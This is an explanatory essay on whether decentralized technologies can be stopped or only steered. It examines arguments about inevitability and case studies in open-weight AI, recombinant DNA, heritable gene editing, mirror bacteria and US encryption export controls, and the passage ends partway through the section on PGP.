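# Stopping or Steering Decentralized Technologies: Encryption, Open-Source Software, DNA Synthesis and Open-Weight AI

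## The claim that technology can be steered but not stopped

A decentralized technology is one that many independent actors can develop or copy and that no single owner can withdraw. Examples include encryption software and, to varying degrees, open-source programs, synthetic DNA and AI models that anyone can download. Many people believe that nobody can stop such a technology, because someone will always have a reason to continue with it, but that governments, companies and professional communities can still guide its development. People who accept this view tend to give up on bans early and focus on standards, safeguards and incentives. Whether they are right depends on two claims, that these technologies cannot be stopped and that they can be steered, and each needs its own evidence.

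Much of the disagreement depends on what "stop" and "steer" mean. Stopping a technology means keeping people from building or using a capability for as long as a control lasts. If the control ends, the technology has only been delayed. Steering a technology means changing who has it, what they use it for, which protections come with it or the order in which its parts arrive, without ending its development. For example, a licence rule that keeps a product out of foreign markets for ten years and then lapses delays the product there, while a rule that lets it ship only with a safety feature steers it. Many measures both delay and steer, since holding back one part of a technology while another goes ahead changes their order. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) uses "slowing down" to cover all three: a general loss of speed (a delay), a shift of effort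 from riskier projects to others (a steer) and a halt to some kinds of work until researchers can be confident of their safety (a stop, which might turn out to be permanent).

### Four technologies

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Civilian researchers began publishing strong encryption methods in the 1970s, and any competent programmer can turn a published method into software. The US tried to limit the spread of encryption abroad mainly through export controls, which require a government licence to provide goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons.

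Source code is the text that programmers write and edit. Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and share. Its authors keep some control over it through licences. The best-known licence condition is copyleft, which requires anyone who distributes a modified program to offer its source code on the same terms.

DNA synthesis turns a sequence of letters in a computer file into a physical strand of DNA. Most laboratories order their DNA from commercial suppliers. Many suppliers practise sequence screening, which means they compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins before making the DNA.

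A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it has learned, and having them is enough to run it. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that its developer controls, so the developer can still refuse a request, change the model or switch it off.

### The argument and its gap

The claim that these technologies can't be stopped rests on four premises. First, many independent actors can build the technology, so development continues even if one of them refuses. Second, each actor gains by continuing, whatever the others do. Third, copies cost almost nothing to make. Fourth, nobody can recall a copy once it has been released. If all four hold, a ban takes the capability away only from people who obey it.

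The finished products are easy to copy and cannot be recalled, but the same may not be true of the inputs needed to make them. Model weights are easy to copy, but training a new model of the same quality takes advanced chips, large data centres and scarce specialists. Making a DNA strand requires a synthesizer and chemicals, even though its sequence can be emailed. Open-source code is free to copy but still needs someone to maintain it. The difference is smallest for encryption, because using a published method takes little more than an ordinary computer.

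A chokepoint is a step or input that most users need and few suppliers provide, so a rule applied there reaches many people at once. In AI Impacts' 2023 summary *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the researcher Rick Korzekwa argues that lessons from nuclear power should apply better to AI if powerful AI needs large facilities and easily tracked equipment than if people can build it from common materials. Even then the comparison is imperfect, because a half-built reactor is easy to recognize, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Chokepoints also weaken as suppliers multiply, prices fall, and developers find ways round shortages, such as distillation, which trains one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. How long a control can last therefore depends largely on how long the input stays scarce.

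The premise that private gain will keep developers building is weaker when they believe the technology is dangerous to them. Grace examines the premise with a two-player game in which a player loses 1 unit by building and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. With those numbers, each player does better to build whatever the other does, which is the arms race that the premise assumes. She then adds a chance *p* that any building destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10. If the other player holds back, building is worth 9 − 20*p* and holding back is worth 0. If the other player builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10. A player should therefore build whatever the other does when *p* is below 0.45, and hold back whatever the other does when *p* is above 0.9. Between those values, the best move is to match the other player, so two players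 who trust each other can both hold back. Grace made up these numbers and presents them that way. Few people ever thought that writing encryption software endangered the person who wrote it, so the premise stands for encryption, but it is in dispute for advanced AI.

The four premises also don't support the second half of the claim, that technology can be steered. If independence, private gain and free copying can defeat a ban, they can defeat steering too. For example, a person who can download a model can try to remove its safeguards. Steering does have the advantage that it can succeed without everyone's compliance. If nine users in ten leave a safety feature switched on, it still works for those nine. How much that is worth depends on the harm. Korzekwa points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with the quantity built, so that two power plants were about twice as worrying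 as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. The same applies to a single engineered pathogen. A measure that reaches 90% of users may not prevent harms of that kind, because one of the remaining users could be enough to cause them.

### Positions on inevitability

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) states a version of the inevitability claim that he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom argues that even if nobody funds a particular line of research, general progress in instruments and understanding will eventually make it so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. He notes that the conjecture could be false if a capability is physically possible but too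 hard to reach with any amount of work, or if people never develop something that they could have developed.

The conjecture doesn't specify when a technology will arrive, so it is compatible with a delay of five years or five centuries. Bostrom allows that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might have happened at another time and place, or not at all. He adds that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and customs around them, and that having a capability does not mean using it. The conjecture is therefore not enough to make a case against a particular control.

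If the order in which technologies arrive matters, people can try to choose it. Bostrom also named this policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, calling it differential technological development. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, built a broader programme on the idea. He calls it "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, and *acc* for acceleration. He favours work that makes it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure computer hardware, and he doubts that profit alone will lead people to this work. His evidence is that past improvements took deliberate effort. The ozone layer is recovering because states agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after decades of climate concern drew in engineers and public money.

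Buterin thinks delaying new technology by even a decade would be very harmful, and he is wary of slowing individual sectors because they depend on one another. Yet when he asked his online followers whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolized or delayed by ten years, large majorities on every platform chose the delay. The poll was not scientific, but the choice is a real one, because restricting who has a technology is one of the most common ways to steer it and can leave a few holders with great power. Buterin also concedes that sorting technologies into defensive and offensive will be imperfect in borderline cases.

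The best-known statement of the full claim comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He called the progress of AI "inexorable" but held that people could still change the order in which developers build things, the applications they choose and the details of the rollout. The essay also backs US export controls on chips, which he expected to give democracies a lead of one or two years. They could "spend" part of that lead on learning how AI models work internally before building much stronger ones. His version of steering therefore included a delay, imposed at a chokepoint in the chip supply.

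In January 2026 Amodei was still describing the arrival of powerful AI as "turbulent and inevitable", in an essay reported by SiliconANGLE (2026). By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was calling on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, though he added that progress will still seem fast. In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the "how" of building AI "matters enormously" when a sizable number of actors can build it. He is not calling for a stop, but he does treat speed as something that people can choose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of forces "too powerful to stop". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what the market rewards, but objects to letting the industry regulate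 itself, especially on a plan from the company then winning the race.

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, argues that technology can be neither steered nor stopped. Its essay *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can delay the water, but it still reaches the valley floor. On this account, people will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone decides now. The essay gives two kinds of evidence. First, inventors often reach the same result independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, both found the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Second, civilizations with no contact developed similar things. When the Spanish met the Aztecs, they found irrigation, gridded cities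 and a tax bureaucracy.

Simultaneous inventions show that few technologies depend on one person. They are much weaker evidence of how long a possible invention can go unused, because a list of them leaves out every case in which nobody acted. In one such case, cited by Grace, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, gives another in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never on carts, although handcarts need no draught animals.

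Barnett and colleagues answer the obvious counterexamples by arguing that countries could restrain nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and that human cloning would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage. They say the proper test is a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages and has no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, and they expect every attempt to prevent such a technology to fail. This claim is narrower than the metaphor of the stream and the valley, and they admit that delaying such a technology or regulating its use "may be possible". Drago objects that the claim also risks becoming unfalsifiable, since anything people chose not to develop can afterwards count as not decisive enough. The objection has force, and the nuclear example supports Mechanize less than it seems to. Several states built the weapons, but most never have, and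 steering is meant partly to change who has a technology.

Another reply to the claim of inevitability is that restraint is common. Grace lists valuable technologies that she judges are researched or adopted far more slowly than they could be, for reasons of safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, human genetic modification, geoengineering and early work on recombinant DNA, which biologists paused in the 1970s. She also describes a habit of treating any delay that isn't permanent as no delay at all. This error is easy to make with decentralized technologies, because someone will nearly always get around the restrictions eventually.

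AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded, has looked for clearer cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines a resisted temptation as one in which an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back over harms that would not fall directly on that actor. Korzekwa's summary covers three candidates: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and that challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Climate scientists and activist groups held back research on geoengineering. Laws and costly safety rules, due in large part to public outcry, slowed nuclear power, and review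 boards kept challenge trials rare because of ethical concerns. The main weakness of these cases, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that much of the forgone value would have gone to the public at large, so it is unclear how strongly any single company or state was tempted. The profits from AI are easier to capture. The cases therefore show that societies can forgo large benefits, but not whether they can do so when the benefits would go to the people deciding.

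Other critics dispute the idea of inevitability. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in his newsletter Obsolete, quotes the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that "technology happens because it is possible" and answers that it happens because people make choices, under pressures that other people can alter. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, told the Carnegie Council that the public has come to regard AI as if it were weather, to be forecast and endured. She said that people build AI and that their first option is not to build it. Dignum also makes the factual claim that a very small group of people makes the decisions in most cases, which contradicts the premise that there are many independent actors. Her claim is more plausible for the largest closed models than for a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

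### The Collingridge dilemma

Even people who accept that a technology can be steered face a problem of timing, which David Collingridge set out in 1980. As van de Poel explains in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its social effects to change it in the right direction. By the time the effects are clear, society depends on the technology and change is hard or impossible. This is at least partly for social reasons, as organizations grow around the technology, people invest in it, and powerful groups come to want it as it is.

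One usual response is to anticipate a technology's effects during research and design by consulting widely, but some effects are impossible to foresee. The other is to delay the point at which the technology becomes hard to change, by introducing it as an experiment in limited settings and learning from the results before committing to it. Van de Poel leans towards the second. It suits a technology that somebody can withdraw if the experiment goes badly, which isn't possible with decentralized technologies. The developer of a closed AI model can release it to a few customers, watch how they use it and withdraw it if necessary. Publishing the weights removes that option, usually before anyone knows what people will do with them.

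### Five measures of a control's effect

A control may achieve something before it collapses, or stay in force without changing anything, so judging its effect requires an estimate of what would probably have happened without it, called a counterfactual. The comparison covers five measures of the technology's trajectory, or course over time.

| Measure | Question | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
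| Date of arrival | How much later did people get the capability? | A delay, or a stop if it never came while the control lasted |
| Spread | Which people, firms and countries had it? | Steering of who holds it |
| Uses | What did they do with it? | Steering of its purposes |
| Defaults | What does the product do when its user changes nothing? | Steering of built-in protections |
| Costs to others | What did people who were not the target lose? | The price of any success |

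Dates of independent invention are easy to record but also easy to misread. If other inventors were a year behind, controlling the first one could have delayed the technology by a year at most. For open-weight AI, the important interval is the preparation window, the time between a capability's first appearance in closed models and its arrival in open-weight ones. A window of some months does little to stop a capability from spreading, but it may give software makers enough time to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

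Evidence of what would have happened without a control often comes from places that didn't adopt it. Italy banned nuclear power while France built a great deal of it, so France gives some idea of what Italy gave up, though the two countries differed in other ways. Limiting the use of a technology can also limit its development. AI Impacts reports that safety rules raised the cost of building nuclear plants in the United States by a factor of ten. Fewer plants were then built, which gave builders less practice at making them cheaply and safely.

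Harm to other people is the measure that official accounts are most likely to leave out. Korzekwa observes that regulators are blamed when they approve something that goes wrong, but rarely answer for blocking something good. Grace gives the example of US regulators' ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. Strep A kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban may be responsible for some of those deaths, but how many depends on whether a vaccine would have worked, and nobody ran the trials that could have settled that.

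## Pauses in biology, 1974 to 2026

Regulators imposed the ban on strep A trials, but biologists have also restrained their own research. In 1974 they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Since 2015 scientific bodies have opposed making babies from gene-edited embryos, and since 2024 many have opposed building mirror bacteria, which don't yet exist. A common objection to citing these cases as evidence that technologies aren't inevitable is that biologists held back only because few laboratories could do the work and little money was at stake. If that is right, the cases offer little guidance about technologies that are cheap and profitable.

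### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 researchers could cut DNA with enzymes and join pieces from different species. They usually copied the joined DNA by putting it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. The bacterium was usually *E. coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Scientists at a conference that year asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger, and in April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group to discuss the request.

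The group published its answer in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already carry. The other linked DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. For other animal DNA, they asked colleagues only to weigh their plans carefully. They acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Scientists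 who complied could therefore expect to give up a limited set of experiments for a short time.

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but it was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Although a secret breach would have been hard to detect, its results would have been awkward to publish. It helped that the signatories included some of the people best placed to do the experiments, such as Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic technique, and several others with unpublished results of their own.

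About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and others, met at the Asilomar Conference Center in California in February 1975. They met in particular to consider whether to end the original pause, by then seven months old, according to their published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). They decided that most of the work should resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. These included physical containment, which ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, stayed off limits.

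In June 1976 NIH turned this scheme into detailed guidelines, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. The guidelines set a required combination for each kind of experiment. Experiments with primate DNA required some of the strictest containment, because researchers thought primate DNA was more likely than DNA from distantly related species to carry viruses that could infect people. Laboratories that took NIH money had to comply or risk losing it. Because most American academic laboratories shared this funder, NIH could bind them without a new law. Scientists also knew that their main domestic rivals faced the same rules, so those who held back were less likely to be overtaken by someone who didn't.

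The guidelines did not bind private companies, and Congress considered bills to extend them but passed none. As experience and experiments suggested that the risks were lower than the signatories had feared, NIH relaxed the rules in stages from the end of the 1970s. By the early 1980s most recombinant DNA work needed only basic precautions or was exempt. The restrictions had delayed some experiments by months and others by years, and had steered the rest towards safer bacteria. It is hard to say how much harm they prevented, since the hazards turned out to be smaller than feared.

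The objection about money fits the seven-month pause fairly well. According to the Asilomar statement, the techniques had no practical applications yet, though important ones were expected. The objection fits the guidelines less well, because money arrived while the guidelines were still strict. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and two years later several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert took its experiment to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to get the required containment. Genentech won the race using DNA that chemists had made from scratch, which was subject to looser rules. Academic scientists therefore followed the rules even in a commercial race, but those rules governed how the work was done, so the episode doesn't show whether a ban on the work itself would have survived the same pressure.

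### Heritable human gene editing

Editing genes in some of an adult's cells affects only that person, but editing an embryo can change every cell of the resulting child, including the eggs or sperm, so the child's descendants can inherit the change. Embryo editing became a practical possibility after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap method of cutting DNA at a chosen place. In October 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee said that doctors should alter the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and without making changes that descendants would inherit (UN News, 2015).

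In December the US, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. Its organizers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus. They supported laboratory research on edited embryos that nobody would implant, although this research could make such pregnancies easier to achieve.

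The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the norm within three years. In 2018 news emerged that twin girls had been born from human embryos he had edited (Distillations, *The CRISPR Babies*, 2025). Chinese authorities charged him with "illegal medical practices", and he served three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. He has since gone "from repentant to defiant" (Stein, NPR, 2025) and vows to resume the work.

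The case shows how little a norm can do against one determined person when the tools are widespread. He needed no rare machine or large budget, only skills that many laboratories have and the help of people who could perform IVF. But the reaction did not fit the inevitability argument, in which one defection forces rivals to follow. Scientists condemned the experiment, and his government imprisoned him. The norm failed as a complete stop, but no later births from edited embryos are publicly known outside his experiment, which is a good record for limiting spread.

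Many countries have laws that support the norm. NPR (2025) reported that US regulations prohibit editing genes in embryos that could become babies, though some observers thought the Trump administration might change this. NPR also reported on the first company to announce that it would try to make gene-edited babies. Its co-founder, Cathy Tie, said she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency". The company later took the name Manhattan Genomics and recruited advisers including a prominent IVF doctor and two reproductive biologists from a major primate research centre.

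Undark (2026) reported that Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, which Tie attributed to "co-founder conflict", and that she started another company, Origin Genomics. Undark named two other startups, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, that had considered developing embryo editing and perhaps using it in pregnancies. Preventive, whose backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, describes its work as strictly for research, according to a brief Inshorts news summary, *Biotech startup Preventive pushes boundary of embryo gene editing*.

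Tie hopes to get around the federal prohibition through "Right to Try" laws, which several states have passed to give patients access to unapproved treatments. It is far from clear that a state law could do this. This account of her plan comes from a critical source, the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

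*Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in June 2026 that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. In late September, Origin was still testing its technology in cells, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026). As of late 2026, the US prohibition stands and no company has announced a pregnancy, but several people with money and expertise are working towards being able to start one.

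A great many laboratories could edit an embryo, and they have refrained partly because there was little money to be made from it. Most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can already have their IVF embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, so editing would have offered them little. Any clinic that tried it also faced prosecution or lawsuits. Investors now think there may be a market, so the norm will be much harder to maintain over the next few years than it was over the previous ten. The bioethicist Hank Greely fears that Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things will carry over to embryo editing, where "the things you are breaking are babies", as he told NPR.

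### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once. But chemists can already make some mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA, while other scientists are trying to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. Someone who combined the two skills might eventually build a mirror cell.

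In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that a mirror bacterium could escape most of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many predators might be unable to eat it.

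Adamala and colleagues argued that a lack of usable food, the most obvious natural limit on mirror bacteria, might not stop them. Many nutrients have a handedness, but the group said that *E. coli* grows well on nutrients that have none, that such nutrients are common enough in nature, and that engineers could add the ability to digest ordinary sugar. They could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They also distrusted safeguards such as making the bacteria depend on a chemical found only in laboratories, because evolution or human error could defeat such a safeguard and anyone with the bacteria could remove it fairly easily.

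Most of the group had begun as sceptics, and some had previously had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria. They recommended that nobody permit or fund research with that goal, and that governments prevent the production of a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They also suggested monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA, similar to the screening of ordinary DNA orders. They wanted no new restrictions on mirror molecules for use as drugs, which last longer in the body than normal ones, and they thought most research on synthetic cells should continue.

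Other scientists are less sure of the danger or the timing. The magazine article *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that some doubt anyone could make a mirror organism soon. David Bikard, a synthetic biologist at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, thinks current data indicate that a mirror bacterium could survive in the environment, but adds that the environment might be toxic to it. Few of the doubters have argued that anyone should build one to find out, and researchers can learn a good deal without building one, for example by putting natural bacteria into a mirror environment.

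Nearly a hundred experts and officials discussed the warning at a Paris conference in June 2025. According to the Institut Pasteur, which hosted it, they agreed that mirror organisms should not be created and that funders could help by refusing to pay for the work. Further meetings followed at the University of Manchester and the US National Academies. In 2026 the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly endorsed "the shared view that such organisms should never be created" (NTI 2026). According to the newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026), the World Health Organization and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers have also published short papers on the need for governance.

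Funders have gone beyond making statements, though some are stricter than others. Several in the United States have confirmed that they won't pay for attempts to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* prohibited federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The ban doesn't cover privately funded work, and according to the policy, stopping the work nationwide would require further legislation. UKRI, Britain's main public funder, is less strict. Its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, updated in June 2026, lists work towards mirror organisms as an example of risky research, but it requires applicants to manage the risks and does not forbid the research.

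The funding record before 2024 gives some idea of what would have happened without that year's warning. A letter in *Science* raised the danger in 1992 and an article in *Wired* raised it again in 2010, as Smith (2025) recalled in *Opening remarks* at the National Academies workshop. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation still gave two grants, together worth nearly $4 million, to researchers who aimed to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). By July 2026, no group was known to be working on a mirror organism, according to Ireland (2026) in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*. The 2024 warning probably deserves much of the credit, because it came with a 299-page technical report and the support of people who had wanted to do the work themselves.

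Mirror bacteria fit the objection better than the other two cases. Few laboratories have the relevant skills, and $4 million is a small sum even for academic science. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, a statement from JCVI, the institute founded by the geneticist Craig Venter, says that interest in the bacteria is purely academic and that chemists can make mirror molecules for medicine without them. Anyone who made the bacteria would also be in danger, as in the version of Grace's game where holding back is each player's best choice whatever the other does. But the danger can deter only people who believe in it. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that others might go ahead because they reject the science, think they can control the risks or want a weapon.

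So far the restraint has required little sacrifice, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in the past two years anyway. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to build one within 10 to 30 years. Over that period the work is likely to become cheaper and more people will probably be able to attempt it, as the UN's scientific advisers pointed out in March 2026. Acting early helps because no company yet has a product to defend. Restraint also has to be much stricter than for embryo editing. The norm against gene-edited babies survived largely intact after one known breach in a decade, but Kalra, Crawford and colleagues argue that the first successful mirror organism might already be impossible to contain.

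## US export controls on encryption, 1976 to 2000

Biologists gave up little money when they held back from embryo editing and mirror bacteria. Encryption was much harder to restrain because, by the mid-1990s, software companies wanted to sell it worldwide. The US government still restricted its export for more than two decades. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and keep some influence over what companies built.

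### Keys and key length

An encryption program uses a method called an algorithm to combine a message with a secret number called the key. Designers usually assume that an opponent knows the algorithm, so security depends on keeping the key secret. Unless the algorithm has a weakness, the opponent has to try one key after another until the message becomes readable. This is called a brute-force attack, and it requires trying about half the possible keys on average.

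Computers store keys as strings of ones and zeros, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, which is 65,536 times as many. A computer that needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key would need about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key. No computer that anyone knows how to build could try every 128-bit key in a practical amount of time. Much of the dispute over export controls was about which of these three key lengths foreigners could buy.

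### Researchers and the National Security Agency

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, for example by courier, which was impractical for strangers on a computer network. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, showed how two strangers could agree on a key even if an eavesdropper heard everything they sent. In a toy version, Alice and Bob use the public numbers 2 and 11. Alice picks a secret number, 3, divides 2³ by 11 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob picks 4, divides 2⁴ by 11 and sends Alice the remainder, 5. Alice then raises 5 to the power 3, and Bob raises 8 to the power 4. When they divide their results by 11, both get a remainder of 4, which becomes their key. The eavesdropper sees the 8 and the 5 but, to find the key, has to work out which powers of 2 produced them. That is easy here, but nobody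 knew a practical way to do it with numbers hundreds of digits long.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, regarded the technique as classified, although it accepted that the two Stanford researchers had seen no secret material. Three mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had worked out the same ideas by about 1974, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history written for the NSA. But GCHQ kept the discovery secret until 1997, so it doesn't show how soon anyone else would have published the technique.

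In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's work, warning that such articles might break arms export law. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) concluded that he had acted on his own, but his letter worried the researchers. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in Stanford's alumni magazine, the university's lawyer thought they could legally publish but advised Hellman to present his students' papers at a conference that October, because the university could more easily defend a professor. The government took no action. The Patent Office did impose secrecy orders on two inventions, a professor's encryption device and a cheap voice scrambler, but lifted both in 1978 after protests.

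The NSA had more success with the national standard. The National Bureau of Standards wanted one algorithm to protect the government's unclassified data, and IBM submitted the best candidate. IBM's key was 64 bits long and the NSA asked for 48. They settled on 56, which made a brute-force attack 256 times easier than with 64. The government adopted the algorithm as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The Senate committee found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient but had not tampered with the design.

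Experts disagreed about how long DES's 56-bit key would be secure. Diffie and Hellman sketched a $20 million machine that could find one key a day. Officials at the National Bureau of Standards answered that a search would take 17,000 years with their existing equipment, and most of the scientists whom the Senate committee consulted expected DES to be more than adequate for at least five to ten years. Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA from 1977, later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the aim was to protect data against competitors but not against a country making "a dedicated effort". Because companies were reluctant to use algorithms outside the standard, the government steered the civilian market by choosing the standard's key length, without banning other algorithms.

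Inman also tried to restrict publication. He first sought a law but found no support in Congress. A study group of academics and an NSA lawyer then proposed a voluntary system, which began around 1981. Authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency could suggest changes or delays. An advisory committee could review disagreements, but authors remained free to ignore the advice. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reported that the NSA had handled about 46 papers, raised concerns about two, and resolved both cases with the authors.

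Cooperation was easy partly because the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and also because the NSA asked for so little. The system lasted about a decade and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as uses of encryption multiplied. It may have kept a few details out of print, but it did little to slow a field whose central ideas were already public. The NSA worried that a major breakthrough might slip through, since journals saw each paper at the same time as the agency's reviewers.

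### The munitions list and 40-bit software

Encryption products were easier to control than ideas about encryption. The State Department kept a Munitions List of military goods that nobody could export without its permission, and the list included software that kept messages confidential. Officials could take as long as they liked over an application and refuse it on general grounds, and the applicant could not challenge the decision in court. The Commerce Department kept a separate list of goods with both civilian and military uses. For these goods, the department had to decide within 120 days, could refuse only for specific reasons, and had to consider whether foreign companies already sold something equivalent. A product on the Commerce list usually needed only one review, after which the company could sell it widely. Companies therefore had a strong incentive to design products that officials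 would move to the Commerce list.

In 1992 the software industry and the government agreed that mass-market programs could move to the Commerce list if they used the RC2 or RC4 algorithm with 40-bit keys and users could not alter the encryption. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks could get much stronger encryption for financial transactions, and American companies could usually get it for their foreign subsidiaries. Inside the United States, anyone could legally make, sell or use encryption of any strength.

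In practice, the export rules also weakened encryption within the United States. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad. Writing a second, stronger version for the home market cost relatively little, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting two versions cost much more. Netscape sold a boxed browser in the United States and Canada that could use 128-bit keys, but limited the version on its website to 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that Americans could replace with a stronger one, and the Council expected that many would not bother.

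The controls also covered products that contained no encryption. If a product was built so that customers could add their own encryption, the State Department and the NSA treated it as a munition. One software company that sold its main product in modules could find no sensible way around this, so its American customers got weaker protection than they otherwise would have.

### PGP, Clipper and Bernstein

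Some encryption software came from volunteers, who had no sales to lose. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American software engineer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption. That June, somebody posted it to Usenet, an international network of discussion groups, and it spread around the world. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years over the export. He said he had not put the program on the internet, and his lawyer said Zimmermann "gave it to friends" as a political statement.

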